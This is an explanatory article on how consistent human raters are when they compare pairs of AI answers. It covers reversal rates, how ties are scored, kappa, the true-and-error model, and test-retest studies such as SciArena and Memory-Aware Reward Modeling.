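# Human pairwise judgements as a gold standard: how consistent raters are on complex tasks

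## Why human comparisons are used to grade AI answers

In a pairwise judgement, a person called a rater reads a question and two answers to it and picks the better answer, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Researchers also call raters annotators, labellers, graders or evaluators. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these judgements in very large numbers to rank models, check automated graders and train new models.

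All of this assumes that a verdict reflects the two answers, and not just when the rater gave it. A rater who prefers one answer today might prefer the other when shown the same pair two weeks later. The frequency of such reversals on long and difficult answers matters to everyone who relies on the verdicts.

### Why compare rather than score

Evaluators ask people which of two AI answers they prefer when a task has no answer key. A program can check a model's answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question against a key, but it can't do this for an explanation of a field of research or a draft contract. Older automatic measures scored a text by its similarity to a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered these measures ineffective for open-ended questions, most of which have no reference answer. In *Chatbot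 Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add that for many complex tasks a definitive truth is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish.

Evaluators could instead ask for a score, say from 1 to 5, but then each rater has to apply the same standard to every answer. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that, for chatbot dialogues, picking the better of two is easier than giving a number because the rater doesn't have to stay consistent across the whole set. Different people may also mean different things by a 4. Chiang and colleagues gave this as their reason for collecting votes rather than scores on a public website, where they could hardly hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric. The idea of comparing pairs is nearly a century old, and *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) traces it to the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

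*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a small model to show how a rater's standard affects comparisons. The rater perceives two answers as having qualities *a* and *b*, and rejects both if both fall below a threshold *r*, the least quality the rater will accept. Otherwise the rater picks whichever is higher. If *r* rises over a year as the rater gets used to better chatbots, the rater will reject more pairs, even though the answers are no worse than before. When the rater does pick a winner, the choice depends only on whether *a* exceeds *b*, not on *r*. Comparisons are therefore much less affected by rising standards than bare scores are, although a higher threshold still changes which pairs produce a winner.

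Raters also notice smaller differences when they compare answers. Two answers that would each earn a 4 may differ in a way that is obvious side by side, and Zheng and colleagues list missing such subtle differences as one drawback of grading answers individually.

One drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of possible pairs grows quickly. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* items, so 6 answers make 15 pairs and 47 models make 1,081. Another is that a win shows only that one item was judged better than the other, not that it is good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which is about computer-generated gestures, warns that a poor item can beat a very poor one by a wide margin. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about training data, where the chosen answer is better than the alternatives but often incorrect.

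### Where the verdicts become truth

The best-known use of human comparisons is the public leaderboard. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes before learning which models wrote them. Arena bases its rankings on these votes, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, and its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears.

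Chiang and colleagues turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each AI model has a strength *s*, and the probability that model 1 beats model 2 is 1 / (1 + e^(*s*₂ − *s*₁)). Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model about 73%. They choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula allows for noise, since the stronger model never wins with certainty. LMArena wrote in 2025, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" Occasional odd votes mostly average out, unless two models are nearly equal in strength.

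Averaging helps much less with automated graders. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person. Zheng and colleagues turned to such judges because human evaluation, which they call the gold standard for assessing human preferences, is slow and costly. Researchers then have to grade the judge, usually by giving it questions with pairs of answers that a rater has already compared and counting how often it picks the same winner. The rater's verdict serves as a gold label, meaning that researchers treat it as the correct answer when scoring the judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that all benchmarks for LLM judges rely on such labels. When an item has only one label, a judge that disagrees with it is marked wrong.

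The third use of human comparisons is to train a reward model, which can then score answers by itself. In the standard method, as Lambert explains it, the reward model scores both the answer the rater chose and the one the rater rejected. Training then lowers the penalty −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to single answers instead of whole AI models. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. If the labels were swapped, training would move the scores in the opposite directions. Developers then train a language model to write answers that earn high scores, so raters' preferences shape the chatbot's behaviour.

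Many developers let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training, so a hesitant judgement counts as much as a confident one.

The uses also overlap. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that their votes shape the leaderboards and that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers.

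### One vote, from question to gold label

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built SciArena, a platform for questions about scientific literature, where readers can follow a verdict from start to finish. One of its published examples is the question of which statistical models capture how polysemy (one word having several meanings) develops and how networks of words grow.

The platform searches for relevant papers and passes the 30 best passages to two randomly chosen models. Each model writes a long answer with citations. Software then removes bold type and bullet points, because these can sway a reader. Here the models were Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic, and o3, from OpenAI. According to both answers, the average number of meanings per word in children's speech rises fast at first and then more slowly. Both cited the same 2016 paper for this. The change of pace came at about 31 months of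 age in Claude's answer and near 32 months in o3's. The o3 answer also explained the measurement, which was a count of the senses that a lexical database gives for each word.

Zhao and colleagues use the pair to illustrate how o3 gives more detail about its sources. They do not comment on the difference between the 31 and the 32. One of the figures may be wrong, or the paper may report both for different measures. A rater would have to open the paper to find out.

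Suppose the rater is a linguist and votes for o3, when the other options were Claude's answer, a tie, and both bad. The vote enters the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry calculation as one more win for o3. A tie would have counted as half a win for each model.

Human votes may also be reused to test LLM judges. Zhao and colleagues drew 2,000 votes from their collection to make SciArena-Eval, a benchmark for such judges, taking 500 from each of four broad fields. In each field, model A had won 250 times and model B 250 times, so a judge that always chose A would get half of them right. They left out ties, reasoning that a tie gives no definite signal about which answer is better. This removes the pairs on which a rater admitted to being undecided, but not those on which an undecided rater picked a side anyway.

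If the linguist's vote is among the 2,000, it becomes a gold label. An LLM judge reads the same question and the same two answers. It scores a point if it picks o3, as the linguist did, and is marked wrong if it picks Claude. The scoring is the same whether the linguist spent twenty minutes with the 2016 paper or could barely choose between the answers. An LLM judge that picked Claude because it noticed a mistake the linguist had missed would still be marked wrong.

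### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

People who doubt labels based on human comparisons tend to say that human judgements are inconsistent. "Inconsistent" can mean four different things here, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the others.

A **reversal** occurs when a rater first prefers one answer and later prefers the other. For example, a linguist picks o3's answer over Claude's, then some weeks later sees the same question and answers, in the same positions and without the earlier verdict, and picks Claude's. Changing from o3 to a tie is a smaller shift, which researchers need to count separately. A study that repeats items in this way is a test-retest study, and a rater's self-agreement is the share of items on which they give the same verdict both times.

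**Disagreement between raters** occurs when two people judge the same pair differently. Suppose another linguist reads the pair once and prefers Claude's answer, perhaps because they like brevity. Neither linguist has contradicted themselves, and both might repeat their verdicts for years. Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be low because consistent raters have different preferences, or because each rater wavers, even if they would all settle on the same preference after enough thought. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a second expert judge a sample of pairs and, separately, had raters judge their own earlier pairs again after at least two weeks.

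In an **order swap**, the linguist sees the same two answers with their positions exchanged. Suppose o3's answer was on the left the first time and Claude's is there now, and the linguist picks the left-hand answer both times. Position bias could explain the reversal, but the linguist might also have reversed without the swap. Only a repeat in the original order can separate the two explanations. The measure that Feng and colleagues built for LLM judges uses order swaps, so it picks up both position bias and randomness, as they acknowledge. Using only repeats in the original order can mislead too, because a rater who always chooses the left-hand answer will never reverse.

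A **cycle** takes at least three answers. If the linguist also judges an answer from Google's Gemini, they might prefer o3 to Claude, Claude to Gemini, and Gemini to o3. No ranking fits these verdicts, even though the linguist judged each pair only once. A cycle can arise because a rater wavers on a single pair. It can also arise because a rater looks mainly at accuracy in one pair and at clarity in another, even if they would give the same three verdicts every time.

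| Event | Who judges | What the rater sees | How often | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | One rater | The same pair in the same positions | Twice, with an interval | Whether that person's verdict holds |
| Disagreement | Two or more raters | The same pair | Once each | Whether people share a verdict; differences in taste and individual wavering both lower the figure |
| Order swap | One rater | The same pair in exchanged positions | Twice | The pull of position, mixed with reversals that would have happened anyway |
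| Cycle | One rater | Three or more answers, two at a time | Once per pair | Whether the verdicts fit any ranking |

Reliability means getting the same result again when nothing relevant has changed, so a rater who reverses a verdict is less reliable. Validity means measuring what one meant to measure. A linguist who always votes for the answer with more citations will never reverse and is perfectly reliable, but the verdicts are not valid if the purpose was to find the more accurate answer. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that LLM judges' high consistency need not mean high accuracy. Unreliable verdicts also reduce validity, because if the question has a right answer, a rater who picks o3 once and Claude once cannot have been right both times.

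### What makes a comparison complex

Choosing between a sound answer and a garbled one takes little skill. The comparisons that matter most to developers are harder, for reasons that tend to occur together.

Length is the most obvious difficulty. Feng and colleagues argue that raters can miss small errors in long and intricate answers, and some of the material is now very long. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, raters compare spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. A task in the public part of the benchmark can come with up to 17 reference files, and a comparison takes over an hour on average.

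The answers often cover specialist material. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore use raters from the relevant occupation, and the researchers who cast SciArena's first votes each had at least two peer-reviewed publications. Even so, raters may not know every part of their field. A linguist who works on medieval syntax, for example, may know little about the statistics of children's vocabulary.

Raters see answers of similar quality partly because of how the pairs are chosen. Chiang and colleagues deliberately show visitors more pairs of similarly strong models, because the order within those pairs is the most uncertain and a vote on them is more informative. Lambert reports that developers who train reward models prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model family they are training. Answers from closely related models can be very similar, so the pairs evaluators hope to learn most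 from are often the hardest to judge.

Finally, a rater usually has to apply several criteria and give one verdict. The experts in GDPval considered correctness, but often also structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance. These criteria can favour different answers. In the polysemy example, a linguist might find that o3 explains the measurement better but that Claude has the right month. The linguist would then have to decide on the spot whether clarity about method matters more than a small factual error.

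## How a rater's reversal rate is measured

To measure a rater's reversal rate, researchers have to show the same person the same pairs twice, which they rarely do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched a library of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Very few of the people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured this self-agreement.

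A rater's reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the number of repeated pairs. Almost every decision in setting up the study raises or lowers the rate.

### Setting up a test-retest study

The researcher first picks which pairs to show again. A random sample is safest, because choosing pairs by their first verdicts can badly distort the result. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on each of 100 pairs, always the same as the majority's, but accidentally votes against it on 20. On a second pass with the same accident rate, the rater corrects 16 of those 20 verdicts and gets 16 of the other 80 wrong, which makes 32 reversals in 100. A researcher who repeats only the 20 pairs on which the rater disagreed with the majority will see 16 reversals, a rate of 80% instead of 32%.

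Abercrombie and colleagues tested raters on four labelling tasks, such as spotting offensive language. For each task they chose 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. When their raters labelled the items again two weeks later, they gave the same label 74.2% of the time. They would probably have been more consistent on ordinary items.

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) has the opposite problem. Its author labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and, when stock phrases recurred weeks or months later, made the same decision at least 99% of the time. The author calls this an upper bound, since repeated stock phrases are the easiest thing to label consistently. Repeating only pairs with an obvious winner would likewise overstate raters' consistency.

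The interval matters because a rater who remembers voting for o3's answer may do so again just to be consistent, which raises self-agreement. Of the 56 papers Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. Two of the papers compared several intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found less consistency after longer waits. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) also found that inconsistency grew with time among people judging documents for search engine tests.

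Two weeks is a common gap between a rater's first and second judgements, and SciArena's raters waited at least that long. In medicine, *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* used gaps of more than 14 days, as professional guidelines recommend, and rotated the images to a new angle each time. The radiologists in *Bringing light to the reading room* waited over six months, because earlier work had shown that readers recognise images after a short gap.

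But a longer wait also lowers self-agreement by giving raters more time to change. They may get better at the job. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after the main labelling work to study what they learned, so a changed label there may be an improvement. Their criteria may also drift. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists disliked one type of processed image more as the reviews went on.

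Such a shift can be large. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Some of this convergence was likely anyway, because the 250 included texts with extreme initial disagreements, and extreme values tend to shrink when measured again. Still, the raters had probably moved towards a shared understanding of the task, which a researcher who saw only their self-agreement might have mistaken for carelessness.

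The software has to hide the first verdict and any notes the rater made, and it should mix the repeats with new pairs. If a session contains only old pairs, the rater can guess that it is a consistency test and try to recall the earlier answers. Psychologists who study choices between gambles put many other choices between repeats. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which each participant made 800 choices in one session. About 200 were distractors, meant to interfere with memory, and the same pair of gambles came back no sooner than 24 choices later. In one of two studies reported in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012), at least 107 other choices came between repeats. Raters could not make that many comparisons between repeats if each pair of professional reports took an hour.

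The researcher can also add catch items to check whether the rater is reading at all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two AI responses were, included pairs of identical responses for this purpose. In a preference study, the rater should mark an identical pair as a tie.

A rater who tends to choose the left-hand answer will show fewer reversals if the answers keep their positions when a pair is repeated, and more if they are swapped. The researcher can therefore swap the answers in a random half of the repeats and report the reversal rate for each half, which shows how much of the rate is due to position.

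Finally, some raters don't return for the second round. Of the 30 people who began the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. Those who return may be more conscientious than those who drop out. If so, the published self-agreement is higher than that of the raters who supplied most of the original labels.

### Scoring ties

If ties are allowed, a rater can change a verdict without reversing it. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs twice. The rater picks the same winner both times on 60 pairs, calls a tie both times on 10, calls a tie once and picks a winner once on 20, and picks a different winner each time on the last 10. Researchers could summarise this record in at least four ways.

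| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Reversals among pairs with a winner both times | 10 of 70 | 14% |
| Reversal rate if the rater had no tie option and guessed when undecided | (10 + 10 + 5) of 100 | 25% |
| Any change of verdict | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Guessing raises the reversal rate to 25%. Half the guesses on the 20 pairs with one tie would contradict the winner picked on the other occasion, which adds 10 reversals. Half of the 10 pairs with two ties would get two different guesses, which adds 5. So a study that forces a choice can find two and a half times as many reversals as one that allows ties, even with the same rater and the same opinions.

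Real verdicts can be just as sensitive to how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers to rank AI-written research proposals on ten topics by five criteria, then derived 150 pairwise judgements per person from the rankings. The two researchers agreed exactly on 44% of the judgements. On another 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and on the remaining 10% they preferred opposite proposals. Counting only opposite preferences as disagreement would therefore raise their agreement from 44% to 90%.

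Most of the gap arose because one rater called ties more often, in 30% to 83% of comparisons depending on the criterion, while the other did so in at most 17%. On clarity, they gave the same verdict in only 20% of 30 comparisons but never preferred opposite proposals. These figures measure inter-rater agreement, but one person can produce the same pattern over time. A rater who becomes more willing to call ties between visits will have low self-agreement but few reversals.

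Scales with degrees of preference also need a rule for what counts as a reversal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated similarity rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, which the paper describes as high stability. For preferences, a one-point allowance is reasonable if the middle point is a tie, because a reversal then requires a move of at least two points. The eight-point scales that some developers use have no middle point. "A is slightly better" is next to "B is slightly better", so the same allowance would count some reversals as agreement.

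### Raw agreement and kappa

Self-agreement on its own can look better than it is. Someone who voted by tossing a coin would still repeat half of their verdicts when there are two options. Kappa corrects for this kind of luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives Cohen's version of the formula:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of items with matching verdicts and *P*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each option is chosen.

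Suppose a rater gives the same verdict on 68% of repeated pairs, with no ties, and chooses A half the time on each occasion. By chance, the rater would choose A twice on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and B twice on another 25%, so *P*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect consistency.

Kappa also depends on what the researcher means by A and B. If they are the left and right positions, and software assigns positions at random, the rater will pick each about equally often, and chance agreement will be about 0.5. If A is instead the stronger of two models, and the rater picks its answers 80% of the time on each occasion, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same verdicts get a kappa of 0. A rater who always preferred the stronger model's answer but slipped on one verdict in five would produce these numbers,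 so a kappa of 0 does not show that a rater has no stable preferences.

*ragR* (2026) contains an extreme case of the same effect. Two raters checked whether 30 statements were supported and disagreed on one. Because one rater had approved all 30, chance agreement equalled actual agreement, at 29 in 30, and kappa was 0. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which tends to be steadier when one option dominates.

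Kappa also depends on the number of options. If a rater uses A, B and tie equally often, chance agreement drops to a third, and 68% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.52 instead of 0.36. This makes it hard to compare kappas from studies with and without a tie option. Studies can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing a full table of counts for first verdicts against second verdicts, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they want.

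### How precise the figure is

Test-retest studies tend to be small because researchers have to pay raters to repeat work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who returned after three days preferred the same AI response as before on 51 of 75 pairs (68%). If the 75 results were independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval would be about 57% to 77%.

The 75 pairs are not independent, though, because each person supplied seven or eight of them on average, and a careless person is likely to be careless more than once. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With *m* = 7.5 and a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the 75 pairs carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 51% to 81%,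 which ranges from near chance to quite good.

Researchers can also estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole groups from their data. Ma and colleagues resampled topics, since verdicts on the same topic tend to be similar. Their interval for the 44% agreement was 30% to 58%. If they had treated the 150 comparisons as independent, it would have been about 36% to 52%. For a reversal rate meant to apply to raters in general, researchers would resample raters instead.

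### From reversals to errors

A reversal involves two verdicts on the same pair, but a benchmark usually relies on one. A simple model relates the reversal rate to how often a single verdict is wrong. It assumes that the rater has a settled preference on each pair, that each verdict departs from that preference with probability *e*, the error rate, and that errors on the two occasions are independent.

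The rater reverses by slipping the first time only, with probability *e*(1 − *e*), or the second time only, with the same probability. Adding them gives the reversal rate:

*r* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

To get from reversals back to errors, solve for *e*:

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Birnbaum and Bahra use the example of a reversal rate *r* of 0.32, for which √(1 − 2*r*) = √0.36 = 0.6 and the error rate *e* is 0.20. With *r* = 0.06, *e* is about 0.03. When reversals are rare, the error rate is roughly half the reversal rate, because an error in either of the two verdicts produces a reversal. When both options come up equally often, kappa equals (1 − 2*e*)², so an error rate of 0.20 gives a kappa of 0.36, the same figure as above.

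A rater can slip both times and give the same wrong verdict twice, where "wrong" means only that the verdict departs from the rater's own preference. At *e* = 0.20, this happens on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all pairs, or about 6% of the pairs on which the rater looks consistent.

If the true self-agreement is between 57% and 77%, and every change is a reversal, the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.32. The formula can't be applied to a study that counts moves to a tie together with reversals unless the two are separated first.

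The formula also leans on assumptions that real raters break:

- **Slips are independent.** Memory breaks this, because a rater who recalls a mistaken verdict may repeat it. So does a misreading that happens every time, such as taking the same technical term in the wrong sense. Both hide errors, and the estimate of *e* comes out too low.
- **The error rate is the same for every pair.** Suppose it is 0.05 on half the pairs and 0.35 on the rest, which averages 0.20. The reversal rates are then 9.5% and 45.5%, or 27.5% overall, and the formula turns this into an *e* of 0.16. Mixing easy and hard pairs makes raters look more accurate than they are.
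- **Slips are equally likely in both directions.** A rater with a bias towards one position, or one model, may slip mostly one way.
- **The settled preference exists and stays put.** If the rater changed their mind between visits, neither verdict need be a slip.

A high enough reversal rate alone can refute the model. When *e* is below one half, *r* stays below 0.5, so a rater who reverses well over half of their judgements in a large sample must be doing something other than slipping at random.

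The last assumption is the most troublesome because two visits are not enough to test it. A reversal rate of 32% is equally consistent with a rater who never changes their mind but slips on 20% of verdicts and one who never slips but has changed their mind on 32% of the pairs.

### Separating slips from changes of mind

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and several co-authors developed the true-and-error model for this problem. Researchers using it must present each choice at least twice in the same session, instead of once, and must run several sessions to follow one person over time. The model treats a reversal within a session as a slip, but allows the person's true preference to change between sessions.

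Let *p* be the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers A. The chance of picking A twice in one session is then

*p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²

To choose A both times, someone who truly prefers A must make no slips, and someone who truly prefers B must slip twice. The chance of a reversal within the session is 2*e*(1 − *e*) whatever *p* is, so these reversals give an estimate of *e*, and the repeated verdicts then give one of *p*.

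Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate this with two invented people, Jane and Joe, who choose between gambles. One gamble is plainly better because it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount. Each person faces two versions of the choice in each of 20 sessions. Jane picks the worse gamble in 33% of her choices and Joe in 30%, so Jane seems slightly more confused.

The pattern within sessions suggests otherwise. Jane contradicts herself in 9 of 20 sessions and picks the worse gamble twice in 2. Her reversal rate of 45% implies an error rate of 0.34. At that rate, someone who always truly preferred the better gamble would still pick the worse one twice in about 2.3 sessions out of 20, so slips alone could explain her record. Joe contradicts himself in 4 sessions, which implies an error rate of 0.11, but he also picks the worse gamble twice in 4 sessions. Slips at that rate would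 produce about 0.25 such sessions. Birnbaum and Bahra conclude that Joe truly preferred the worse gamble in about 24% of his sessions.

The same method would work for AI answers. Suppose raters see each pair twice on one day and twice again two weeks later. They reverse on 18% of pairs within a day, which implies an error rate of 0.10, and their verdicts from different days conflict on 32% of pairs. If a share *c* of the true preferences changed between the days, verdicts should conflict on 18% of the unchanged pairs and 82% of the changed ones. Solving 0.18(1 − *c*) + 0.82*c* = 0.32 gives *c* ≈ 0.22, so raters would have changed their minds on about 22% of the pairs. A study that collected only one verdict per pair on each day would have attributed every conflict to error and estimated an error rate of 0.20.

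The model is also falsifiable. Jake, another invented participant, contradicts himself in 16 of 20 sessions, and in 14 of those the change goes in the same direction. Random slips should go both ways about equally often and affect no more than half the sessions, so Birnbaum and Bahra would reject the model for Jake.

Later versions relax the assumption of a single error rate. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) lets the rate differ between choices and depend on which option the person truly prefers. With two choices, each shown twice, there are 16 possible response patterns and therefore 15 independent frequencies. The fullest version has 7 parameters to estimate, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom for testing whether the model fits. If each choice were shown only once, there would be 3 independent frequencies, too few to estimate the model.

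### Objections to the true-and-error model

Whether a reversal counts as a slip or a change of mind depends partly on definition. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, treat reversals within a brief session as errors, which they call a simplifying assumption. A rater who reverses a judgement after noticing a missing citation on the second reading has changed their mind for a good reason, but the model would count the reversal as a slip. Birnbaum and Wan also report fewer reversals between blocks of choices made closer together in time, and they extend the model to let preferences drift gradually. If preferences do drift, using the session boundary to separate slips from changes of mind is convenient but arbitrary.

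Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, points out that the true-and-error model does not represent how much better one option is than another. A Bradley-Terry model gives two nearly equal answers nearly equal strengths. The true-and-error model has to treat them as a pair with either a high error rate or a true preference that keeps changing, depending on when the reversals occur. This matters for AI evaluation because many pairs are close by design, and a rater who sees almost no difference between two answers may not have a "true" preference.

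Birnbaum used hypothetical data to show that the model can distinguish people with circular preferences from people whose preferences fit a ranking. Cha and colleagues argue that the standard form of the model, which assumes one fixed set of true preferences throughout the experiment, cannot distinguish them in those data. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca let a person's true preferences differ between sessions, so this criticism applies only to the standard form. A second criticism, that there are far too few data, is harder to answer. Ten choices with two options each can produce 1,024 patterns of response, and a typical experiment has 20 observations.

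Cha and colleagues also dispute the evidence that people's preferences shift at all during an experiment. Birnbaum had reanalysed data from 18 people and reported that their repeated choices were not independent. Cha and colleagues applied a different test to the same people and found significant departures from independence in 17 of 540 cases, about 3%, which is no more than chance would produce. Birnbaum and Wan still maintain that the evidence for such departures is overwhelming, and cite further experiments. Both sides' data concern gambles, so they cannot settle how often people change their minds about long AI answers.

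The practical obstacle is time. Schramm notes that these experiments often take several sessions of an hour or more, even though a choice between two gambles takes seconds. One comparison in GDPval takes over an hour, so judging a single pair twice on each of two days would take a rater more than four hours. The rater would also surely remember the first reading by the second. Repeats are kept close together to rule out a change of mind, but with long answers this also makes it easy to repeat the first verdict from memory. Slips would then look rarer than they are, and changes of mind more common.

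## Studies that asked raters to judge the same AI answers again

Two recent studies showed people the same pairs of AI answers twice and counted how often they kept their preference. ChatGPT users preferred the same answer 68% of the time after three days, while researchers judging long scientific answers repeated their verdicts 94% of the time after at least two weeks. Both studies collected only one verdict per pair on each visit, so neither can separate slips from changes of mind the way Birnbaum's model does.

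### Personalised answers, three days apart

The lower figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which studied whether people like chatbots that remember them. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each built a profile from their ChatGPT history and supplied their own recent questions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine facts about the person and once without. Participants compared the two answers using five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better and B much better.

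One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The answer generated without memory said it depended on the running time and asked what "them" meant. The answer generated with memory used a stored note about a film trilogy and suggested one film an evening. The participant found this answer slightly better.

Another participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. Both answers recommended two blocks of focused work, and the one with memory put the first at noon, when this person tends to be most productive. The participant rated the answer without memory much better and gave no reason. Ratings like this depend on taste and on what the person had in mind that day, so the same person might easily prefer the other answer on a second reading.

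Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total, without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted a match when a participant preferred the same answer both times, even if the strength of the preference changed. Choices matched in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) first judged "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) first judged "slightly better".

The sample is too small to show that stronger preferences are more stable, though one would expect them to be. If both kinds were equally stable, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in six. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to 37 percentage points, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person supplying several pairs. The researchers still acted on the gap, setting aside the slight preferences and building and testing their reward model on 291 pairs with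 a "much better" verdict.

The remaining 32% may include ties as well as reversals. A tie on the second visit counts as a failure under the researchers' definition, because the person no longer prefers the same answer, but they do not report how many such ties there were. None of the repeated pairs had started as a tie, since the 46 and 29 pairs add up to 75. In the main data, 148 of 821 verdicts (18%) were ties, so 75 pairs drawn at random would almost certainly have included some. The researchers therefore probably repeated only pairs that had a winner the first time, or left initial ties out of the count.

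The error rate depends on how many of the 24 changes were moves to a tie. If participants called no ties on the second visit, all 24 were reversals and the error rate is about 0.20. If they called ties as often as in the main data, 13 or 14 were moves to a tie. That leaves 10 or 11 reversals, a reversal rate of about 14%, and an error rate of about 0.08.

The researchers describe their reward model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% self-agreement on strong preferences. This comparison makes the model look closer to its limit than it is, because noise in both of a rater's verdicts lowers self-agreement, while the model is scored against only one verdict. If every change was a reversal, 73.9% self-agreement implies that about 15% of verdicts are errors, so a model that always predicted each person's settled preference would match about 85% of the labels.

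### Scientific answers, at least two weeks apart

SciArena's first votes came from 102 researchers, all PhD or other graduate students, who each had an hour of training. To check these votes, Zhao and colleagues randomly selected 100 questions from each of four broad fields, along with the two answers to each question. They had the original raters judge the same pairs again and also gave each pair to a second expert with a closely related background.

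| Field | Same rater, twice | Kappa | Two experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 94% | 0.91 | 82% | 0.76 |
| Healthcare | 91% | 0.89 | 87% | 0.82 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 96% | 0.94 | 78% | 0.70 |
| Engineering | 93% | 0.91 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Average | 94% | 0.91 | 82% | 0.76 |

Some of the changes may have been moves to or from a tie, so the average reversal rate is at most 6% and the error rate at most about 3%. If the raters repeated all 400 pairs, the 95% interval for the 94% self-agreement rate is about 91% to 96%, without adjusting for several pairs coming from one person. With 100 pairs per field, the difference between 96% and 91% could easily be due to chance, so the fields are too close to rank on self-agreement.

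The difference between the two kinds of agreement is more informative. If experts disagreed only because they make occasional mistakes, two experts would agree with each other about as often as one expert agrees with themselves. They agree with each other much less often, so some of their disagreement must be lasting. If two experts have opposite settled preferences on a share *d* of pairs, and every change of verdict is treated as a reversal, they should disagree on 6% of the pairs where their preferences match and 94% of the rest. Solving 0.06(1 − *d*) + 0.94*d* = 0.18 gives *d* ≈ 0.14.

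The same calculation gives about 20% for the humanities and social sciences and 5% for healthcare. Historians and economists may differ more in what they want from an answer than medical researchers do, but with only 100 pairs per field, this explanation is tentative.

Part of the lasting disagreement may arise because SciArena voters normally write the question themselves and know what they hope to learn, while the second expert had to guess.

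Zhao and colleagues reported weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, but they do not explain in their account of the test how they weighted the four options, one of which was "both bad". Across all 20,832 votes, 44% went to A, 45% to B, 8% to a tie and 3% to "both bad". Two verdicts drawn at random from these totals would match about 40% of the time. If the sample had the same mix, unweighted kappa would be about 0.90 for self-agreement and 0.70 between experts. On that assumption, the weighting hardly changes the first figure but raises the second.

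The account also omits details that readers need to judge the 94%. It doesn't give the number of raters who did the repeats, so a few unusually careful people may have supplied most of them. It also doesn't mention whether the software hid the earlier votes or whether the answers appeared in the same positions both times.

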